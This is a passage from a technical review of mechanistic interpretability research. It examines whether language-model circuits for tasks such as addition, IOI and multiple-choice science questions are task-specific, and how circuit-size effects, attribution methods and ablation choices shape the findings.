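The argument about processing implies that a model needs separable signals, but not that it needs separate neurons. Suppose one signal adds (1, 1) to the activations of two neurons and another adds (1, −1). Both signals use both neurons, but the sum of the activations depends only on the first signal and their difference only on the second. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that networks with high-dimensional representations may not need explicit modules even for complex tasks. Language models have thousands of dimensions in the residual stream, so the pressure to use separate neurons might be weak.

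Interference during learning doesn't guarantee separation either. In the toy model that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, two tasks needed different values of the same coefficient, and it settled on a compromise. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five related calculations at once, which should have created interference. Specialization was weak without a penalty on the weights. The deepest hidden layer scored 0.28 on a measure of how far each weight matters to only one calculation, compared with 0.88 under a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero.

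These results suggest that sparsity, rather than interference alone, can drive specialization. But sparsity does not obviously explain specialization in language models, which are usually trained with weight decay. Weight decay resembles the L2 penalty in these experiments, which shrinks weights without eliminating them and produced less specialization than the sparsity penalties. The small networks also learned closely related calculations, one of which reused another, so sharing weights was more useful for them than it would be for a model that learns both grammar and physics.

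Han and colleagues take the similarity to the brain as evidence that modularity is a general principle of intelligent systems. That inference is weakened by the fact that language models learn from text that people wrote, so the two systems did not develop independently. The similarity to the human brain is also open to dispute. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, a network analysis of skills and model parts, concludes that language models lack highly localized specialization and partly resemble the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals.

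Researchers could test the interference account directly by training one model on passages that each require a single kind of reasoning and another on passages that combine several, with the same total amount of each kind. If interference during processing causes separation, the second model's groups should overlap less than the first model's.

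## Whether a task's circuit is specific to that task

Han and colleagues found separation between neurons but did not test attention heads. Li and Subramani tested circuits made of neurons and circuits made of heads and whole MLP blocks on the same tasks. In the revised version of their study, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but disabling them harms much the same tasks whichever task they came from. Disabling a neuron circuit harms its own task most, though these circuits hardly recur. The neuron result is stronger because the other circuits contain so many of each model's MLP blocks that overlap was almost inevitable.

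### A separate circuit for every example

The six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, IOI and three multiple-choice tasks. In CopyColors, the model gets a passage about coloured objects and picks the letter for one object's colour. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain school science questions. The five models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, along with Qwen3-4B.

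Most circuit searches average attribution scores over all prompts. Li and Subramani instead looked for a circuit *C<sub>i</sub>* on each of 1,000 examples, keeping the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit *S* then contains every unit *c* that appears in at least half of these:

$$S = \Big\{\, c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge 0.5 \Big\}$$

They measure consistency as *reuse*, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

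$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example's circuit has 70 components and 60 of them are in *S*, its reuse is 86%.

They then zeroed the circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on new examples. To measure necessity, they compared this drop with the drop from zeroing a matched random control. For the specificity gap, they compared it with the average drop from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits.

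They used two attribution methods throughout, attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance signal. To compute this signal, it passes the answer's score backwards through the model and divides it among the units of each layer, keeping the total the same from layer to layer.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
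|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Mean ablation gave the same pattern, so the contrast does not come from feeding zeros to later layers. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for components, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

### Counting the MLP blocks

Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, but only 26 of them are MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks nearly all the blocks above nearly all the heads. Suppose the circuits for two tasks each contain 22 blocks. Each circuit leaves out four, so together they leave out at most eight and share at least 26 − 8 = 18, whatever the tasks. If the circuits contain no heads, their Jaccard index is at least 18/26, or 69%.

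The real circuits are close to this example. Gemma-2-2B's six task circuits have 22 to 25 components each, 19 to 24 of them MLP blocks. The table compares the average overlap between two tasks' circuits with the overlap expected if each circuit had the same number of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random. The figures are calculated from the circuit sizes Li and Subramani report for EAP-IG.

| Model | Components per circuit | MLP blocks per circuit | Shared by two circuits | Expected by chance |
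|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 23 | 22 of 26 | 20 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58 | 20 of 28 | 30 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98 | 33 of 36 | 59 | 33 |

In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits for different tasks share only two more components than expected by chance. In Llama and Qwen3-4B, they share almost twice as many as expected by chance, and the excess includes many attention heads. The circuits in Qwen3-4B share 59 components on average. At most 31 of these can be MLP blocks, so about 28 or more are heads, compared with roughly four expected by chance.

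The number of MLP blocks in each circuit also explains much of Gemma's high reuse. An example's circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 24 components, of which 20 to 24 are MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. Even if the blocks were chosen at random for each example, every block would appear in more than half of the circuits and so enter *S*. Reuse would then be 83% to 99%, compared with the observed 91% to 100%. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, each task's circuit includes about 30 to 45 heads that recur in at least half of the examples, while random selection would produce none.

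Li and Subramani also tracked reuse in another model, OLMo-2-1B, during training, using a stricter rule that a unit must appear in 95% of the examples. Reuse was highest early in training, when the model could hardly do most of the tasks, and fell later. An earlier version of the study includes a checkpoint with almost no training, where reuse was already 56% to 59%. The model has 16 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit has 27 components, so reuse would be 56% or 59% if 15 or 16 blocks were in almost every circuit and no attention head was. High reuse can therefore occur before the model has learned anything about addition, because a whole MLP block writes more to the residual stream than a single head does.

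### Ablating too much to see a difference

Circuit size also affects the specificity gap. Zeroing a Gemma-2-2B circuit removes about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A model with four MLP blocks left will probably fail at any task, whichever four they are. If zeroing any task's circuit reduces addition accuracy from 100% to zero, addition's gap is 100 − 100 = 0, even if removing a small part of its own circuit would have been enough to stop the model adding.

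This happened in the earlier version of the study, which included Qwen3-8B and reported the drops separately. In its two Llama and two Qwen models, ablating addition's own circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99 or 100 points, and ablating another task's circuit lowered it by an average of 99 or 100 points. This result cannot show whether addition uses different components from the other tasks.

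The gaps are larger for circuits with fewer MLP blocks. With RelP, circuits in the two Gemma models contain 4 to 13 of the 26 blocks, and the average gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. RelP circuits in the Llama and Qwen models mostly contain more than half of the blocks, and their average gaps are 0.1, 1.1 and −1.0 points. The overall RelP average of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from Gemma. With EAP-IG, every circuit contains more than half of its model's blocks, and no model has an average gap above 2.7 points. The gap appears where the ablation leaves most of the blocks running, but two closely related models are not enough to establish a rule.

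Results from smaller circuits support the same conclusion. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components on each example instead of 10%, the addition circuit was specific to that task in most of the models.

None of the 30 EAP-IG component circuits can have a fully matched random control, because each contains more than half of its model's blocks. A circuit with 22 of 26 blocks, for example, needs a control with 22 other blocks, but only four are left. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 blocks, leaving none. Li and Subramani do not explain what they did instead. If the controls had fewer MLP blocks than the circuits, they would do less damage and make the circuits look more necessary than they are. This may be why necessity averages 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with RelP, whose circuits leave more blocks for the control.

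### Shared and exclusive parts

To find out which components caused the damage when zeroed, Li and Subramani split the circuits of each pair of tasks into three parts: components in both circuits, those only in *A*'s and those only in *B*'s. They zeroed each part separately. For this test, they included a component in a task's circuit only if it appeared in every example's circuit, which made the EAP-IG circuits about a third as large as before.

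Ablating the components shared by both circuits did the most damage on five of the six tasks. On those five tasks, ablating the components found only in the task's own circuit did no more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type. Li and Subramani suggest that these exclusive components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant to the task but unable to support it alone.

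Addition is the exception, because zeroing the components found only in its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This is the clearest sign of specificity at the level of components, and it comes from the experiment that removes fewer of them at once. The components exclusive to addition probably include several whole MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, practically every addition example has all 28 blocks in its circuit, while examples from the other tasks average 17 to 22. Addition apparently needs some blocks that the other tasks don't, which fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that many heuristics in the later blocks together produce the answer.

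The result holds in only one direction. The other tasks depend on components that addition also needs, so no ablation in this experiment disabled any of those tasks while leaving addition intact.

### Seventeen components that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six task circuits, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The circuits are small enough that they did not have to share this many. The smallest contain 16 MLP blocks each, so 16 is the most that all six could share. If each circuit's MLP blocks were chosen at random, all six would share only about three.

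Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general work, such as retrieving stored knowledge and converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. They did not examine the blocks themselves, but they recorded where each of the three shared heads attends from the last position of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Attention to the marker that opens the text | Attention to the body of the prompt |
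|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% |

L4H10 behaves as an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token and so brings in little information from the prompt. One of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues removed from their lists did the same. L15H18 attends more to the body of the prompt than 99.9% of the model's heads do, and it concentrates on whatever the task is about. It puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the logical terms in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI. L9H21 attends unusually strongly to the answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks.

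L15H18 thus seems to do a similar job in each task, using different information. A list of shared components would not distinguish it from L4H10, although only L15H18 appears to fetch information that the answer depends on. Attention patterns do not prove this, since a head can attend to the digits without affecting the sum. Replacing only L15H18's output with its output on another prompt would test it. If the head supplies the information, the model should shift towards the other prompt's answer in all three tasks: addition, Boolean logic and IOI.

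### Specific neurons that rarely recur

Neuron-level circuits make up a much smaller part of the model, so the effects of ablating them can differ more between tasks. The circuits also vary greatly in size. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 neurons, the EAP-IG circuits have the following sizes.

| Task | Neurons in the circuit |
|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 173 |
| ARC Easy | 460 |
| Addition | 851 |
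| IOI | 1,824 |
| Boolean logic | 2,862 |
| CopyColors | 6,874 |

The specificity gap does not correct for these differences in circuit size. The CopyColors circuit has 6,874 neurons, while the other circuits average about 1,230, so part of its gap could come from size. The ARC Challenge result is more convincing because that task's circuit is much smaller than the others. Zeroing its 173 neurons, 0.07% of the total, removed more than half of the accuracy on ARC Challenge. Zeroing the other tasks' circuits, which average almost 2,600 neurons, removed less than a third.

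On four of the tasks in Gemma-2-2B (addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks), removing another task's neuron circuit lowers accuracy by 26% to 31%. Removing the task's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition to zero and on the other three by 55% to 72%. Neuron circuits are therefore partly specific to their tasks, but removing one also substantially harms other tasks. The remaining two tasks show no gap between removing their own circuit and removing another task's. On one of them, Boolean logic, the model scores 51% with two possible answers, which is about chance, so it shows no ability that removing a circuit could reduce.

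Larger neuron circuits are less specific, as in Han and colleagues' experiments. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons on each example instead of the top 10%, the gaps fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 points with RelP.

Apart from the two ARC tasks, no pair of neuron circuits has a Jaccard index above 0.19. But differences in circuit size limit the index here too. Even if all 173 ARC Challenge neurons were in the CopyColors circuit, the index would be only 173/6,874, or 0.025. The sizes that Li and Subramani report imply that, on average, about a fifth of the ARC Challenge neurons are in the circuit of a given task outside ARC, compared with about 1.3% expected by chance. So the neuron circuits of unrelated tasks share neurons, and some of the damage that the circuits do to one another may come from this overlap.

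Circuits may also overlap because the tasks share a format. Three of the six tasks require a letter as the answer, and their corrupted prompts only reorder the options, so attribution scores neurons that connect an option to its letter higher than neurons that store the facts. With RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tasks overlap by 0.46 to 0.86, although CopyColors is about colours in a passage and the ARC tasks are about science.

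### What low reuse means

Reuse of about 4% could mean that the model handles each example with a different mechanism. It could also result from how the circuits are defined.

Each example's circuit has a sharp cut-off. If the cut-off is a score of 1 and a neuron scores 1.05 on half of the examples and 0.95 on the rest, it will be in only half of the circuits, although its effect hardly varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of searches for sparse circuits. Scores vary between inputs even when researchers measure effects by actual patching instead of estimating them, and selecting a fixed share with the highest scores turns small fluctuations into different circuits. The study could check exact patching only in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and Greater Than tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes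 the same instability in circuits for whole datasets, where EAP-IG returns noticeably different circuits for new samples of the same kind of prompt.

Some of the variation reflects the content of the prompts. Li and Subramani show this most clearly with features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. On IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and zeroing them left accuracy at 100%. When they zeroed the top 10% of features for each example, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ from sentence to sentence.

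A rule that keeps only the features that recur across examples will miss those that stand for particular names. If one feature stands for "Mary" and another for "Alice", neither will appear in half of the examples, even if the model always selects the name by the same procedure. A model may therefore reuse few neurons or features across examples and still apply one procedure to many different contents.

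Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) go further in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, arguing that circuits are specific to the prompt even within a fixed task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) say in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that these circuits for single IOI prompts still fall into recurring families. They also tested directly whether different circuits compute different things, by giving five small Pythia models a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The procedure stayed the same, but the tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common.

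Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits, which differed between bands and even between repeated searches within one band. Yet the connections found only for one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, and the model continued to work. As a control, they trained small transformers on two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected a difference. The experiment shows that two different circuits can compute the same thing, although copying is a much simpler task than answering a science question.

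### Do features behave better than neurons?

In Gemma-2-2B, sparse-autoencoder features behave much like neurons. Li and Subramani had expected that the features might combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. This table gives each gap as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy, so that tasks with different baselines can be compared.

| Unit | Mean reuse (%) | Mean specificity gap (%) | Mean units in a task circuit |
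|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4 | 29.7 | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3 | 28.3 | 226 |

Features reach the same specificity as neurons with a tenth as many units. Most of the gain in reuse comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% with neurons to 41% with features. Without addition, features and neurons have similar reuse. Using a dictionary with four times as many features made little difference.

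The features also reproduce the residual stream imperfectly. The share of its variance they leave unexplained ranges from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. Li and Subramani kept this unexplained part fixed when they zeroed features, so the ablations could not remove anything in it. That makes it hard to tell whether the low reuse is a property of the model's computation or of the dictionary.

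### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of attribution method changes a circuit more than the choice of task does. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task average 0.23.

Part of this contrast again comes from how overlap is counted. EAP-IG's circuit for addition in Gemma-2-2B consists of 24 MLP blocks, while RelP's contains 11 blocks and 7 heads. The two circuits can share at most 11 components, which gives an index of 0.35 even if the methods agree perfectly about which blocks matter most. But the difference in composition is still a disagreement about which components belong to the circuit. EAP-IG also tends to select components from earlier layers than RelP does. The methods don't agree well before the cut-off either, with a rank correlation between their component scores of 0.39 to 0.61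 in the Llama models and 0.13 to 0.42 in the Gemma models.

Neuron circuits contain only neurons, so a different mix of heads and blocks cannot explain why the two methods disagree on them. The two methods' neuron circuits overlap by more than 0.3 only for addition, yet both kinds have a mean necessity of about 0.5. Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore each be necessary for a task, much like the alternative IOI circuits that Chen and colleagues found. This can happen if the task needs neurons from both sets, in which case each method has found only part of what the model uses.

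A comparison between tasks therefore has to use one method throughout, and its result needs to hold with the other method too. The specificity of neuron circuits holds with both. For components, the two methods disagree in Gemma. They agree in the Llama and Qwen models, but the ablations there remove too many MLP blocks to be informative.

### Too coarse a unit, or deliberate-looking reuse

Li and Subramani offer two explanations for the overlap between component circuits. The first is that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse. An MLP block in Gemma-2-2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks can both depend on it without sharing any neurons. The second is superposition. Models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so even one neuron can serve unrelated purposes.

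The other explanation is that models reuse the same operations for many tasks, and that this helps them generalize. A head that fetches the relevant items from a prompt would be useful in tasks involving addition, logic or names. On this view, the shared components help the model solve each task, and a search for task-specific circuits would discard them.

The evidence supports the first explanation for MLP blocks and the second for at least some heads. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing one task's neurons hurts other tasks at most about half as much as it hurts that task. The damage should be about equal if the tasks shared the computation inside the blocks, so they seem to use mostly different computations within a shared block, with a smaller part in common. Head L15H18 fits the second explanation better because it attends to the digits, logical terms or names that each task requires.

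Neither explanation supports concluding that two tasks share an algorithm because their circuits share components. Merullo and colleagues drew that conclusion from a 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects, but CopyColors, which closely resembles Colored Objects, overlaps about as much with addition. The connections between components also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, could raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

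Li and Subramani suggest selecting components by how much more they matter for one task than for others, rather than by how much they matter for that task alone. The resulting circuits would be smaller because they would leave out most of the blocks that every task needs. Zeroing one of these circuits would leave the model with some of its abilities, so a specificity gap could appear if the tasks do use different components.

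## Why the studies reach different answers

Some of the experiments seem to contradict each other. Ablating five attention heads can halve a model's math score while barely changing its scores on general benchmarks. In other experiments, performance on a task fell about as much when another task's circuit was ablated as when its own was. The table lists what each study ablated and tested, with N for necessity, F for faithfulness and S for specificity.

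| Study | Unit | Group size | Ablation | Models | Tasks | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Head | 28–29 of 384 | Counterfactual | GPT-2 Medium (0.4B) | IOI, Colored Objects | N |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neuron | 1.5% of later layers | Mean, zero | Llama3-8B and three others | Arithmetic | N, F, S |
| Mondorf and colleagues | Entry of a module's output | 13–39% | Mean | 0.06B | Ten string edits | F |
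| Chen and colleagues | Edge | Under 4% | Zero | GPT-2 small (0.1B) | IOI, eight other benchmarks | N, F |
| Bair and colleagues | Head | 5 | Zero | 1B–14B | Math, code, general benchmarks | N, S |
| Nam and colleagues | Head | 26–53% | Zero | Llama-3.1-8B and three others | Math, syntax, common sense, word tasks | N, F, S |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Entry of the residual stream | 1% | Zero | Llama-3.1-8B and others | Grammar, comprehension | N |
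| Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle | Edge | 0.7–3% | Counterfactual | 2B–8B | Five formal, five functional | F |
| Kisako and colleagues | Edge | 2.5% | Counterfactual | Qwen3-8B and four others | Sums, conversion, parsing, grammar | F |
| Han and colleagues | Neuron | 0.1% | Counterfactual | 24B–123B | 46 in four domains | N, S |
| Li and Subramani | Head or MLP block | 8–10% | Zero | 2B–4B | Six | N, S |
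| Li and Subramani | Neuron | 0.07–3% (Gemma-2-2B) | Zero | 2B–4B | Six | N, S |
| Shilov and colleagues | Neuron | Up to 128 | Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | Varied prompts | N, F |

Additivity is missing from the last column because none of these studies ablated two tasks' groups separately and then together.

### The unit and the amount removed

Li and Subramani come closest to isolating the effect of the choice of unit, since they used the same tasks, models and attribution methods for components and for neurons. With EAP-IG, the average specificity gap was 0.7 points for components and 29.4 for neurons. But the two kinds of circuit cover very different shares of the model. A typical component circuit in Gemma-2-2B includes 22 of the 26 MLP blocks, and therefore 85% of the model's neurons, while the neuron circuits include between 0.07% and 2.9%.

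Neuron circuits may look more specific partly because ablating one removes much less of the model than ablating a circuit of larger components. In both neuron studies that varied group size, larger groups were less specific. A fairer comparison would remove equal amounts. For example, one could compare ablating the MLP block that matters most for a task with ablating the 9,216 neurons that matter most for it anywhere in the model, which is as many as one block contains. If ablating the scattered neurons were still much more specific to the task, the difference would be due to the finer unit.

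Whether capabilities appear to come from separate attention heads depends on which heads a search finds. Removing the math heads in Llama-3.1-8B hardly affects general benchmarks, but removing a universal head in the second layer disables nearly every capability.

The choice of unit also determines which tasks can have a group. When Li and Subramani zeroed the neuron circuit for IOI, accuracy on the task did not change. The name is found and copied mostly by attention heads, so a study limited to neurons could wrongly conclude that no small group is necessary for IOI.

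### Overlap, damage and faithfulness

Overlap, ablation damage and faithfulness measure different things, so two tasks can look separate by one metric but not by another, as formal and functional language tasks did.

The same measure, faithfulness, can suggest that two tasks share a mechanism or that they use separate ones, depending on whether researchers look for one circuit for both tasks or one for each. Rai and colleagues found circuits for mixtures of two tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sequence completion alone had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI, but the circuit for a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases.

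Studies can also disagree because a single random group, used as a control, can be unusually harmless to ablate. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) repeats the random control ten times for several small models. On a task called Successor in an OLMo model, ablating the selected group lowered performance by 80.5 percentage points, twice the drop from ablating one random group. The average drop over ten random groups was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1, which reduces the ratio to about 1.4. In another comparison, the ratio rose from 30 to 34, but the random groups' average effect was only −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. Dividing by a number so close to zero makes the ratio almost arbitrary. A difference in points, reported with the spread of the random groups, is more reliable.

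### How the IOI circuit's score changed

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that a circuit's score can change a lot even when the model, task and circuit stay the same. They re-tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference.

When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit rather than the heads outside it, the isolated circuit's average margin in favor of the right name rose to nearly 150% of the full model's. Ablating only the outside heads keeps every connection between the circuit's own heads, including some missing from the published circuit, such as those from previous token heads to name movers.

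The method of averaging over prompts also mattered. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. The ratio of the average leads, which is the measure Wang and colleagues used, is 4/4.1, or 98%. The average of the two prompts' ratios is (75% + 1,000%)/2, or 538%. When Miller and colleagues calculated a ratio for each prompt, some exceeded 10,000%. The ratio of averages can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit matches the model on few individual prompts.

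Mean ablation also requires a choice of prompts to average over. Miller and colleagues found that larger samples gave higher scores, and that averaging over about four prompts reproduced the 87%. They suspect that averages from a few prompts still favour particular wrong names.

The choice of replacement values mattered even more for a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that identifies which of three sports an athlete plays. The circuit worked under mean ablation, which uses average values, but its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues used values from other prompts. Values from a basketball player's prompt push the answer towards basketball, a bias that average values don't introduce.

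In one case, matching the methods removed the disagreement. An earlier study tested three circuit searches on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs and got fairly weak results. It defined the correct circuits by zero ablation, but the searches used counterfactual ablation, and two of them removed whole nodes rather than edges. When Miller and colleagues used counterfactual ablation of edges throughout, all three searches recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

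### One set of proof tasks, many overlap scores

Natural prompts mix vocabulary, grammar and format, which makes it hard to tell whether two circuits differ because of the method or the task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, avoided this problem with artificial proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model is given the available facts and a goal, and must produce the next step. Four atomic tasks use a single rule, such as proving "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q*. Five compositional tasks combine rules, such as proving "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" when the facts don't prove *r*. The names and irrelevant facts vary at random while the rules stay fixed.

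One study trained transformers with about 416 million parameters, some dense and some with most weights fixed at zero. It compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model that had 75% of its weights at zero. For each model, it listed the ten heads with the most connections in the circuit, then averaged the Jaccard index of the two lists over matched cases.

| Comparison of the two models | Jaccard index | Random baseline |
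|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, ties resolved by head order | 0.666 | – |
| Top ten heads, ties resolved at random | 0.028 | – |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Top ten heads by weight attribution, no ties | 0.00585 | 0.00534 |

The index fell from 0.666 to 0.028 because ties were handled differently, while the models, circuits and scores stayed the same. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, so when the program took tied heads in a fixed order, the same heads tended to fill the remaining places on both lists. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would have an index of about 0.005, so 0.028 may still reflect a little real agreement.

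A high index can also be uninformative, because random sets of connections can score almost as high. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the groups of connections had an index of 0.78 to 0.80. For the sparse model, random sets of the same sizes scored 0.75 to 0.77. The two extractions did, however, rank the connections more similarly than expected by chance.

These comparisons are between two models, whereas most of the earlier ones are between two tasks in one model. The problem with ties affects any fixed-length list of heads ranked by a count. It doesn't much affect attribution scores, which are rarely exactly equal, or frequency cut-offs, which keep or drop all tied heads together.

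To test what a compositional circuit adds to the atomic ones, Sheng and Fu also ablated the units of each compositional circuit that were in none of the matching atomic circuits, using the sparse model after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the compositional tasks fell from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. These units appear to serve only the combination of rules, though the way they were selected made the atomic result likely, since each atomic circuit already does its task with the other candidate units ablated. When Sheng and Fu compared equal-sized sets of these units and of other units from the same circuit, matched by layer and score, the difference varied by task.

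### Model size and the choice of tasks

Model size does not explain why neurons look specific and components do not. Neuron groups were specific in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and in much larger ones. Han and colleagues found similar patterns across their six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 for overlap between tasks and 0.59 for ablation damage.

Component circuits would not necessarily be more informative in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 MLP blocks and 5,120 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of its components could include every MLP block. If attribution still ranked the MLP blocks above the heads, every task's circuit would contain all 80 blocks, and ablating any one circuit would remove them all.

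The choice of tasks has a clearer effect. Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks that seemed to need the same procedure and found the same heads, while the 46-task study mostly compared tasks from different domains and found different neurons. These results are compatible, but no experiment has tested attention heads on all 46 tasks using groups small enough to leave most of the model running.

### What heads do in ordinary text

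Studies of a single task can also misidentify a head's function. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an Anthropic tool that shows what a head attends to across a broad sample of text. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that a head's behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Earlier work had identified an attention head in an early layer as part of the mechanism for breaking lines at a fixed width, where it attends from each line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, the same head also attends from the second token of a year to the first (the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and from later pieces of a long word to earlier pieces. The head's internal activations for the three behaviours form separate clusters.

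Ablating one attention head could harm performance on line-breaking, dates and long words together, and a specificity test would count the head as shared. But the three tasks might have nothing in common except the head. Its output is a vector with many dimensions, so it can affect each task through a different direction, and later components can respond to each direction separately. A single neuron cannot do this because it always writes in one direction. Heads can therefore be too coarse a unit, as MLP blocks are, because one head can serve several unrelated functions.

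The opposite error is to describe a head as more specialized than it is. Researchers had found another head selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most strongly are multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it, including in dialogues and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, though they are not fully convinced.

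Controlled prompts can also give a clean result that covers only part of what a head does. One test used 185 sentences that each named a country, four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98% of them, a third head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. But in ordinary text, some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places.

These are a few hand-picked heads, and the evidence comes mostly from attention patterns and activations rather than from ablating heads and measuring the effect on tasks. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so a broader survey is now practical.

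### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

If heads combine unrelated computations, researchers could look for units in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study from the company Goodfire, split each weight matrix *W* into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c \vec U_c \vec V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input, given by *V<sub>c</sub>*, and writes one direction in its output, given by *U<sub>c</sub>*. The matrices of an attention layer contain the weights of all its heads, so a piece can extend over several heads. Training adjusts the pieces to meet these conditions:

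- They add up to the original weights, apart from a remainder that training keeps small.
- As few of them as possible are necessary for any given token.
- Removing the unnecessary pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output almost unchanged.

The last condition is stricter than the ordinary faithfulness test, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the example of two pieces that a model can lose together but not separately. This could happen if one piece raised the logit of a wrong answer by 5 and the other lowered it by 5. Removing both would leave that logit unchanged, so an ordinary test could count both as unnecessary. To catch such cases, the training searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage.

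Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, and together they carried out behaviours such as attending to the previous token. Ablating one head in such a model would remove part of several computations, but perhaps would not remove any of them completely.

Luger and colleagues suspect that larger models also distribute some behaviours over several heads, but say they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The Goodfire result is a possible example, but only in a very small model. The method also assumes that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and it rewards pieces that are rarely necessary. A sparse result therefore isn't independent evidence that the model is modular, although the method can show which division works best. The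 study did not compare capabilities such as math and reading.

### The case for neurons

Goodfire has also published a paper in defence of neurons, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these networks on every forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

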